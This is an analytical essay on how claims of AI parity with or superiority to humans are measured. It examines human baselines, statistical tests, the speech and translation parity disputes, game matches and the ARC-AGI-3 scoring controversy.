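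The adjusted rows are even less certain. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark, so Epoch reweighted the scores. The same method predicted that the model would score about 37% on the full benchmark, almost double its actual score. Epoch said it was unsure whether the adjustment was any good, but still suggested 30% to 50% as the most informative human baseline and expected AI systems to pass it by the end of the year.

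Epoch also selected FrontierMath questions that needed little background or matched the participants' training, because it wanted to compare reasoning and no mathematician knows every field the benchmark covers. Epoch thought AI was very likely already superhuman on the full range of problems, simply because of its broader knowledge.

### What reviewers find behind the human score

Epoch published enough detail for readers to dispute its human baseline, which is unusual. Many benchmarks have no human score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, found 146 papers with a human baseline and 305 without one.

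Where a human baseline exists, it is often weak. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that current methods are neither rigorous nor transparent enough to support the "super-human" claims based on them. Wei and colleagues built a framework from the measurement literature and applied it to 113 human baselines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, lists the main failings that such reviews have documented: researchers test few people, choose those who are easy to reach, give humans and models different questions, and omit any estimate of uncertainty.

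SuperGLUE and SQuAD are well-known language benchmarks. SuperGLUE combines ten tests of language understanding, and SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. By 2023 the best systems had outscored the human baseline on six of the ten SuperGLUE tests and on both versions of SQuAD. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023) checked the original papers to find out whose scores made up the human baselines.

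On most of the SuperGLUE tests, humans answered only a sample of the questions that the systems answered, and on six of the ten tests that sample was 100 questions. One of the six was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which humans scored 89.0% and the best system scored 92.4%. The 95% margin of error on a human score from 100 questions is about six points either way, so the system's 3.4-point lead is within the sampling error.

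The people who worked on the tests were paid between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour, though pay for one test was not reported. The 2,257 online workers for ReCoRD, a reading test on which machines beat the human score, received the lowest rate. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay was one reason the machines won, but they did not test this by paying people more. The SQuAD researchers advised their workers to spend a minute or less on each question.

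The method of scoring humans also varied from test to test. On most SuperGLUE tests, the human score was based on the majority vote of several people, while on one it was the average of individual scores. In the first version of SQuAD, the researchers treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the others' as the truth, so a correct answer could count as an error if the others had marked a different phrase.

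Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that such choices favour the systems over humans. That is fair for low pay and for the first SQuAD, but a majority vote usually helps the human side because it removes one person's careless slips. The systems that beat a vote of five people on BoolQ would probably have beaten a typical member of the group by more. Overall, the baselines are too inconsistent to show who was ahead.

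### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a much greater effort to find strong human opponents for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They asked members of the public how far they agreed with a policy, had them exchange typed messages with a human or an AI persuader, and then asked again. They measured how much more agreement rose, on a 100-point scale, than it did among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

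The researchers tested four groups of humans, one of them twice. The first was a representative sample of UK online workers. The second was made up of talented amateurs, invited from about the top tenth of 1,154 contestants in a four-round tournament. The third was made up of elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies for debate and were paid to do research in advance. The fourth was made up of canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Every group except the first competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

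| Human persuaders | Number | Basic pay per hour | Preparation | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Policies 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
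| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of paid research and 7 of practice in all | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the random sample was almost twice its lead over the debaters. Job titles were a poor guide to skill at this task, since the professional canvassers did no better than the amateurs who had come through the tournament.

The coaching used the AI that had beaten the debaters. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

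Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for any individual who had matched the AI. Each person had only a limited number of conversations, so the highest raw score in a large group partly reflects luck. To correct for this, the team pulled each person's estimate towards the group's average, more strongly where there was less evidence. The highest of the 318 corrected estimates was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Without the correction, three people scored above the AI by a margin that would normally count as statistically significant, but if everyone had been equal to the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16 such results.

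The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers held it to human speed and length. It normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also closely predicted its effect, whether a person or an AI made them. If volume is what matters, recruiting even better debaters might not have closed the gap, because they would also have needed to type faster.

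In a final experiment, the AI and the canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. The AI raised 21.3 pence more per person than an unrelated chat did, and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more. The effects on political attitudes faded greatly. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect was 1.9 points, and the team could no longer detect the humans' effect.

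Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that their human persuaders were writing to strangers. Canvassers and debaters also normally work by speaking. The study supports the claim that AI is more persuasive than several kinds of skilled people in typed conversation. The evidence behind most claims that AI has surpassed humans supports much less.

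### A representative adult and a scale for everyone

Two proposals from 2026 would replace hand-picked opponents with a standard human reference. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving AI systems the same tests, under the same conditions, as a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, evaluators would report the percentage of people that a system outperforms.

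The ten percentages form a profile, so an outstanding score in one faculty cannot hide a poor one in another. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to equal the best person in the sample, but chose not to because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. Hackenburg's team had the same difficulty with its best individual persuader.

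A representative sample works well for claims about people in general but poorly for claims about experts. Few adults in most countries play Go seriously, so a mediocre Go program could reach the 99th percentile and still lose to any strong club player. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability, and they would want further scrutiny even of a system that reached the 99th percentile in every area.

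Romero and colleagues want to measure AI systems against everyone alive. They rate the difficulty of a question by the share of the world's population, p, who would answer it correctly, and define its level as L = −log_B(p). If the base B is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a thousand at level 3. A system's level in reasoning or knowledge would then have the same meaning on any benchmark. The team estimates B separately for each of 18 such dimensions, because the rule of thumb that each level up cuts the share of people who answer correctly to a tenth may not hold for all of them.

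Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the team starts from published results, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They give a language model a question, a description of the people who answered it and the percentage who got it right, and ask it to estimate what percentage of all humans would get it right. To check the method, they have the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and they report low errors for the best version of their prompts.

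That check cannot be applied to people whom no test has covered, such as adults in countries that do not take part in these surveys, and the estimates matter most for them. The method also uses language models to help set the human standard that people will use to judge language models. Romero and colleagues present their work as a first step, and for now the scale is more useful for comparing the difficulty of questions than for declaring that a machine has surpassed humans.

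### Cost and shelf life

Developers can reasonably object that good human baselines take too much work. The persuasion study needed a three-week tournament to find its amateurs, and Shankar's team could not recruit anyone from outside the team. To confirm a lead as small as Microsoft's 0.16 points, an ImageNet annotator would have needed to label about 73,000 pictures, even if the machine's score were exact, which would take about 1,200 hours at one picture a minute.

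Establishing a narrow lead over humans requires a large sample of test items, but a developer can use a smaller one by waiting for a wider lead. The 1,500 pictures that were too few to separate an error rate of 4.94% from the human rate of 5.1% were enough, later in the same year, to separate ResNet's 3.57% from the human rate. Testing more people is a separate expense, and a developer who cannot afford it can still claim to have beaten the people it did test.

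The other complaint is that baselines go out of date before anyone can use them. People's results on a fixed test remain valid and can be compared with several generations of systems. But the baseline loses its use when the test becomes too easy and researchers replace it with a harder one, as Romero and colleagues point out. Their scale is meant to solve this, because a new benchmark would need only difficulty ratings and no new human volunteers.

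Describing a human baseline takes little effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers state how many people they tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also recommends that developers without a human baseline explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. In 2015, He and colleagues gave most of this information in a single paragraph near the end of their paper. The textbook that repeats their comparison describes the baseline only as "a trained human".

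## Parity, human level and superhuman: what each word commits the claimant to

After choosing which humans to test, a developer has to choose a word for the result. "Parity", "human level" and "superhuman" mean different things, and each needs a further detail to be a complete claim.

| Word | What the claimant has to state | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | A margin, in the units of the score | The two scores differ by less than the margin, in either direction |
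| Human level | A point in the human distribution, such as the median or the 90th percentile | The machine reaches that point |
| Superhuman | The humans it surpasses: the average person, the typical expert, the best individual or everyone | The machine scores higher than those humans, by more than chance would explain |

The same score can justify one word and not another. In Epoch AI's mathematics competition, o4-mini-medium scored three percentage points above the average team and four below the best one. Taken at face value, those scores make the model human-level if that means matching the average team, but not superhuman if that means beating the best team. Whether it reached parity depends on the margin allowed, since a five-point margin would put it at parity with both the average and the best team, and a two-point margin with neither.

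Superiority to every human is the hardest claim to support, because nobody can test everyone. If a machine beats 300 randomly chosen people, up to one person in a hundred could still be better than it, at the usual 95% confidence level. Chess and Go largely avoid this problem because their rankings identify the strongest players, so a match against one of them can stand in for testing everyone.

### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

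Researchers often claim parity after a significance test finds no difference. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if machine and human were equally good. If that figure is below 5%, they call the difference significant. Otherwise they have failed to show a difference, which may only mean that they collected too little data. With a small enough sample, almost any two translators will show "no significant difference". *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) warns that a parity claim based on a small sample may be no more than a Type II error, which means failing to detect a difference that exists.

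An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person claiming parity. Before seeing the data, the claimant names a margin, δ, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Let d be the true difference between machine and human. The claimant then has to reject both the hypothesis that d is −δ or lower and the hypothesis that d is +δ or higher, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely between −δ and +δ. Drug regulators use a test of this kind to decide whether a generic medicine is absorbed like the original.

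A developer whose system really matches humans can improve its chances of passing an equivalence test by running a larger study, because more data narrows the confidence interval. If "no significant difference" is enough, a larger study can only put the claim at risk, so the developer has a reason to keep the study small.

A small experiment by Microsoft researchers shows how the verdicts can differ. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) describe a guessing game they ran at a conference. Visitors saw a correct transcript of something said on the telephone, alongside a human's version and a machine's, and guessed which was the human's. They were right in 188 of 353 trials (53%), not significantly better than chance.

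The 90% confidence interval for the visitors' success rate runs from about 49% to 58%. The two kinds of transcript count as equivalent if the margin is ten points around 50%, but not if it is five. If visitors had kept up the same success rate over twice as many trials, the ordinary test would have found that they could tell the transcripts apart. Stolcke and Droppo call the result preliminary and claim only that telling the two apart is not easy, which the data support.

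### Match scores and ratings

Five games are a small sample, so AlphaGo's 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol is less decisive than it looks. If two players are equally strong and no game can be drawn, all 32 possible sequences of results are equally likely. A given player wins all five games in one sequence and exactly four in another five, so the probability of that player scoring 4–1 or better is 6/32, or about 19%. Anyone who defines parity as "no significant difference" would have to conclude from the score that AlphaGo and Lee were at parity.

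The score of Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov is weaker evidence still. Deep Blue won two games, Kasparov won one, and three were drawn. If two players are equal, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two of three decisive games. Across the 1996 and 1997 matches, Kasparov won four games and Deep Blue three, although IBM had strengthened the machine in between. IBM could truthfully say that its computer had beaten the world champion in a match, but the score did not establish that the computer was the better player.

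Luck cannot explain AlphaGo's later results. Around the start of 2017, a newer version won 60 fast online games in a row against leading professionals. If the players were equal, the probability of that would be one in 2⁶⁰, or less than one in a quintillion. Assuming the same chance of winning each game, 60 straight wins put that chance at about 95% or higher, with 95% confidence. The same calculation for the match against Lee gives a lower bound of only about 34%. The professionals may have taken casual online games less seriously than a televised match, but that could hardly account for 60 losses.

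Chess organizations turn results into ratings with a formula named after the physicist Arpad Elo. When player A, rated R_A, meets player B, rated R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 2,800 who meets one rated 2,600 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76, which means about 7.6 points from ten games. Working backwards, a 95% expected score corresponds to a lead of about 510 points.

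The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to every player in a group would leave its predictions unchanged. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool of players who compete with one another. Humans earn their ratings mostly against humans, and today's chess engines earn theirs almost entirely against other engines, on lists with their own starting values, hardware and time limits. The best engines have ratings of more than 3,600 on such lists, and Magnus Carlsen's record for a human is 2,882. Nobody doubts that the engines would win, but the difference between these ratings does not measure the gap, because humans and engines play too few games against each other to align the two scales.

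### Conversational speech, 2016 and 2017

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) announced that a Microsoft system could transcribe telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. They used a standard test from 2000 with two parts: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, omitted or wrongly inserted, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript.

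Earlier researchers had often put the human error rate at 4%, but the source of that figure was an undocumented "personal communication", so Microsoft measured the rate again. One week the team added the test recordings to the audio a commercial supplier regularly transcribed for the company, without saying they were special. One person transcribed each short segment and another corrected the transcript.

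The supplier's error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, and the machine's were 5.8% and 11.0%. Each part contains a little over 21,000 words, so the machine's lead on Switchboard was about 20 words. Stolcke and Droppo later reported that neither difference was statistically significant.

IBM suspected that the human error rates were too high and commissioned its own measurements. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers work independently. The transcribers were chosen for their past performance and were familiar with the rules behind the reference transcripts. They listened to the recordings three or four times, and a senior colleague then checked their work.

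| Transcriber | Switchboard error | CallHome error |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's supplier | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's machine | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's machine | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Average of IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Best of IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |

IBM's machine beat Microsoft's human figures on both parts of the test, but it fell short of IBM's own human figures, so Saon and colleagues did not claim parity. Stolcke and Droppo objected that IBM had picked its best transcriber by looking at the test results, which makes human performance look better than it is. They were right, but the average of IBM's three transcribers still beat both machines. Stolcke and Droppo also noted that IBM's transcribers apparently heard whole conversations, while Microsoft's heard isolated segments, as the machine did. Some of the human errors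 in Microsoft's figures look like the result of haste. Its supplier's staff left out the word "I" 73 times on CallHome, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber.

Saon and colleagues also complained that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers appeared in the machines' training data. Stolcke and Droppo answered this well, though their check relied on only four unfamiliar speakers. Their machine did worse on those four, with an error rate of 7.5% against 5.9% for the others, but the human transcribers also found them harder, by almost the same amount.

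Microsoft had a reasonable case for parity with routine commercial transcription, but not with careful professionals on CallHome, and it had no equivalence test to establish even the first. Stolcke and Droppo ask how much human effort should be allowed, since more transcribers who could consult one another would presumably do better. That effort has no natural upper limit, so a claimant has to say how much of it the human figure represents.

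These systems are now outdated, and recent results depend heavily on the recording. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compares automatic transcripts of American radio with a human's and reports an error rate of 5.14%. A second human's transcripts of a subset differed from the first's by 2.57%. The paper calls the gap between the two rates "modest", but the machine's rate was twice the human's. This result would count as parity if the claim allowed a margin of three percentage points, but not if it allowed only one.

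Either people or machines can do better on difficult audio. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a test in which both picked out licence-plate numbers from degraded radio messages. People did better than Google's recognizer in every condition, but a recognizer based on OpenAI's Whisper beat them in one condition, where the signal had only short bursts of errors. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) reports that when two people talk at once, the machine often transcribes only the louder one, while human annotators typically transcribe both.

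An average can also hide large differences between machines. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) reports that two commercial systems had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% when one person dictated in a quiet room, but 34.7% and 8.8% when the same person whispered. The study includes no human transcribers, but it suggests that a system could match them under one condition and fail badly under another.

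### Chinese news in English, 2018

Microsoft's next parity claim concerned translation. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) were unusually explicit about what they meant by parity. They first defined it as a bilingual person judging a human translation and a machine translation to be equivalent in quality. They then replaced this with a definition they could test, "no statistically significant difference" between the two sets of scores, which is a weaker condition for the reasons above. They also said that the result might not extend to other languages or subjects.

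Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The best machine averaged 69.0, and a professional translation that Microsoft had commissioned averaged 68.5. The human translation that came with the test averaged only 62.1. Microsoft could have claimed superiority if it had used that one as its baseline, but it chose the better translation, which made the test harder for the machine.

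Microsoft released its data, and two groups retested the claim within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, replaced the crowd workers with professional translators and had them choose between the human and the machine version. They varied whether the translators saw single sentences or whole articles. Where the question was which version conveyed the source more adequately, the results, leaving out ties, were:

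| Unit judged | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 86 | 103 | No (p = 0.244) |
| Whole article | 104 | 74 | Yes (p < 0.05) |

Some translation mistakes are visible only across a whole article. In one article about a new app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". Any one of those names might pass in a single sentence. When other translators judged the quality of the English without seeing the Chinese, they preferred the human version for both single sentences and whole articles.

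The single-sentence result agrees with Microsoft's finding but does not establish parity. If the judgements are independent, the 90% confidence interval for the share of choices favouring the human runs from just under 40% to about 51%. That extends slightly beyond even a generous margin of ten points either side of an even split.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined the origin of the 2,001 Chinese sentences. Only half were originally written in Chinese. The rest were translations of English news, which Microsoft's system then translated back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the native Chinese half did have a more varied vocabulary. Five raters, who could see the neighbouring sentences, ranked the human translation and the machine translations from Microsoft and Google. The team converted the rankings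 into scores with TrueSkill, a rating method similar in purpose to Elo's.

| Sentences and raters | Human | Microsoft's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Originally English, all raters | 0.772 | 1.059 |
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.939 | 1.199 |
| Originally Chinese, two professional translators | 2.247 | 1.197 |
| Originally Chinese, three bilingual researchers | 1.324 | 0.940 |

Human translations scored significantly higher on sentences originally written in Chinese, while the machine's lead on the other sentences was not significant. The professional translators saw a much wider gap between human and machine than the researchers did, and agreed with each other more often. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed the scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers, using only the sentences originally written in Chinese, and again found a significant human advantage. This result is the most damaging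 to the original claim because the reanalysis used Microsoft's raters and method and removed only the easier sentences.

The retests had weaknesses too. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* criticizes the low agreement between their raters and the failure to calculate in advance how much data was needed. It also recommends counting distinct translations rather than repeated judgements of the same ones. By that standard, Läubli and colleagues' 178 verdicts on articles provide less information than verdicts on 178 different articles would, because more than one translator judged each article.

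Members of both groups later combined their evidence. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) report that one of them checked translations of 150 sentences for errors without knowing who or what had produced them. At least one error appeared in 118 of the machine's sentences and 81 of those by Microsoft's professional translator. A second professional translation, which an editor had polished to read smoothly, had errors in 103 sentences, often because it left something out. Raters found no significant difference in adequacy between that translation and the machine's, so comparing the machine with a different human translator could have supported the parity claim.

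They recommend hiring professional raters, showing them whole documents, translating from texts in their original language, judging fluency as well as accuracy, and not polishing the human translation heavily. WMT, the annual translation competition that had supplied the test, adopted two of these changes in 2019, when it used only original texts and let raters see the surrounding document. An English–Czech system that had outscored human translation in 2018 scored significantly below it under the new rules.

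Current evaluations produce very different results from those of 2018. At recent WMT competitions, annotators have marked individual errors in both human and machine translations. According to Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three tested in 2024. That year its best rank was second of 15, and one of the two human translations into German came ninth of 19.

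The exception in the earlier years was Chinese to English, the direction of Microsoft's claim, where the human translation ranked twelfth of 16 in 2023. But annotators found errors in 87% of that translation's segments, so a machine that outranked it was not necessarily better than a careful professional. A ranking also lacks a margin, so it cannot establish parity. The evidence now supports saying that the best systems outscore the human translations commissioned for these tests, under stricter rules than Microsoft used.

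The raters have also become a limiting factor. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds low agreement among people who mark translation errors. On some tasks, language models agree with the human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with one another. Noisy judgements make real differences harder to detect, which unfairly helps anyone who claims parity on the basis of "no significant difference".

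### Measuring beyond the best human

Most tests take their correct answers from people, so the scores can mislead once a machine is better than those people. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a machine that is always right scores 95%, and someone who shares the key's mistakes scores higher. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that conversational speech has no objective answer key, because the reference is a human transcription.

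Faulty reference answers can also change which system appears best. Kim and colleagues replaced the names in human reference translations with other names, then used automatic scoring programs to rank nine translation systems against the altered references. The order changed in up to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems, although the systems' translations stayed the same.

Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to explain when such measurement is possible. In 1970 a grandmaster could have ranked chess programs roughly correctly by grading their moves. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because the grandmaster's preferred move was no longer always the best one. Someone who loses to two engines cannot necessarily tell whether one is far stronger than the other, but games between the engines show which is stronger and by how much. These games do not directly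 measure how far an engine is from human level, though older engines that played both people and newer engines provide a rough link.

When an AI system has no opponent to beat, its performance can sometimes be checked against independent evidence. Accident records can show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and a proof checker can confirm a proof that no mathematician had found. Manheim's medical example is harder to check. Suppose a program finds cancer on a scan where every radiologist sees healthy tissue. A test based on the radiologists' labels counts this as a mistake. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, the program was right, but this is discovered only if someone goes back and checks.

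Treatment recommendations are harder still to test, because doctors would reject advice that looked wrong to them, and nobody would find out what effect it would have had. A randomized trial could compare patients treated on the program's advice with patients treated on the doctors', but the doctors would have to agree to give some patients treatments they believed were inferior.

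## Whether human and machine compete on equal terms

Humans and machines can take the same test under very different conditions. Seven conditions cause most of the disputes, but they don't all have to be equal for a result to be meaningful. A calculator doesn't have to slow down to a clerk's pace, for example. A difference is fair if it would also exist in ordinary use and the claim allows for it. It is unfair if the organizers created it for the test, or if it decides the result through something other than the ability being claimed.

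| Condition | Part of what the machine is | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The machine is also faster in ordinary use | The humans face a deadline that the real job does not impose |
| Number of attempts | The system normally makes several tries, and its reported cost includes them | The developer reports the best of many runs against a person's only one |
| Tools | Users get the tools together with the machine | The humans lose tools they would normally have |
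| Prior practice | Training produced a general skill | The machine practised on near-copies of the test, and the humans did not |
| Speed of input | The claim is only about who wins | The claim is about strategy, but fast hands decide the contest |
| Computing budget | The developer states the cost, and a user could reasonably pay it | The score depends on spending that nobody would repeat outside the test |
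| Restrictions on the task | They remove something the claim does not cover | They remove what one side does badly, and the claim ignores this |

### Fast hands and a smaller game

StarCraft II is a war game in which both players act at the same time, so it rewards quick hands as well as planning. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, five games to none each. DeepMind pointed out that the program averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either man. Players who studied the recordings objected that, despite this average, it made more than 1,000 precise actions a minute in short bursts during the decisive fights. AlphaStar could also take in every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around it. Komincz then beat a version that had to use the camera.

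DeepMind consulted Wünsch and set new limits for the version it described in *Nature* that October, which had to use the camera and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. That is less impressive than sweeping two professionals, but it is better evidence of good strategy.

OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five choose from more than 100 characters. For the program's 2018 matches, OpenAI allowed only 18 characters and gave every player an invulnerable courier to deliver equipment. Both teams followed the same rules, but the program had learned only this version of the game, while its opponents were used to the full one. After complaints, OpenAI restored the usual single courier, which opponents can kill, for two exhibition games against professionals that August, and the program lost both. In April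 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none, still with only 17 characters allowed. OpenAI could fairly claim to have beaten the champions at a reduced form of Dota, but it retired the program without testing it on the full game.

By the time it faced OG, OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota against itself. That much practice would rule out a claim that it learned faster than OG, but doesn't weaken the claim that it played better.

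### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small computer games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games wait for the player to move, so fast reactions don't help. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private so that developers can't train on them.

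To obtain a human baseline, the foundation brought almost 500 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. They were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried most games, and each person had one attempt, with a cut-off at 30 minutes. The baseline for a level, h, is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. If a system finishes the level in a actions, its score is

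S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

as *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, gives it. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels count for more in the score for a game, which can't exceed 100% however efficient the system is. The foundation also stops a system that uses five times the human median on a level, a limit that its human testers did not have.

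The formula combines completion and efficiency, so very different performances can get the same score. A system could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and never finishing the rest.

A typical person does not score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation says humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two testers solved each one, and it revised or dropped games that did not meet this standard. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the results for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of the 14 people who tried one game solved it, while all ten who tried another did. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. momom2, a pseudonymous forum user, made a rougher estimate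 of 40% to 80%.

momom2 accuses the foundation of choosing its measures to guarantee a high human score and punish anything lower. The foundation does give a reason for squaring the ratio, which is that a linear score would award 50% to a system that needed twice as many actions as a person. But the complaint about selection is fair. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, it contrasted humans who could solve 100% of the games with AI systems that scored below 1%. The human figure counted games that somebody had solved, while the machine figure was an efficiency score for a single system. Selecting games that people can solve also favours the human side, so a machine that wins on them has overcome a handicap.

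### One model, two scores

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's score began with an earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, the 55 that the foundation uses to test commercial models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, blamed the foundation's harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and short notes. When this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn while gradually losing the evidence it needed.

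OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it, but allowed general settings that all of a provider's customers can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could create a "potential parity issue", but he would accept this if testers reported the settings and costs.

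When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the foundation therefore tested it in two ways. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following results for the semi-private games, with costs rounded to the nearest $100. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

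| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

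Astra's higher scores cost less, so extra computing can't explain them. By contrast, OpenAI's o3 improved from 75.7% to 87.5% on an earlier ARC test when OpenAI used 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Memory mattered far more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. If "none" means no private reasoning, preserving that reasoning can't explain the 96.7%, and the handling of long histories must matter too.

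OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. Astra achieved this score on OpenAI's harness, which, according to a footnote, changed two settings to match real-world use and did not specifically target the test. The table compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, as TNW noted while admitting that its first report had made the same mistake of comparing scores from different harnesses.

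The published 99.9% was also the best of six runs, while each human tester had one attempt per game. An embargoed draft of the announcement gave 98.6%, according to Live Science. Both numbers are in the foundation's table, so OpenAI probably just switched from the maximum-effort run to the higher-scoring one. The choice made little difference, since even the worst run with the adapter scored 96.7%.

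ARC Prize concluded that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" in action efficiency, based on Astra's action counts in the maximum-effort run with the adapter. The overall score of 99.9% could not have shown this by itself, because that score is capped at 100%.

### The case for each figure

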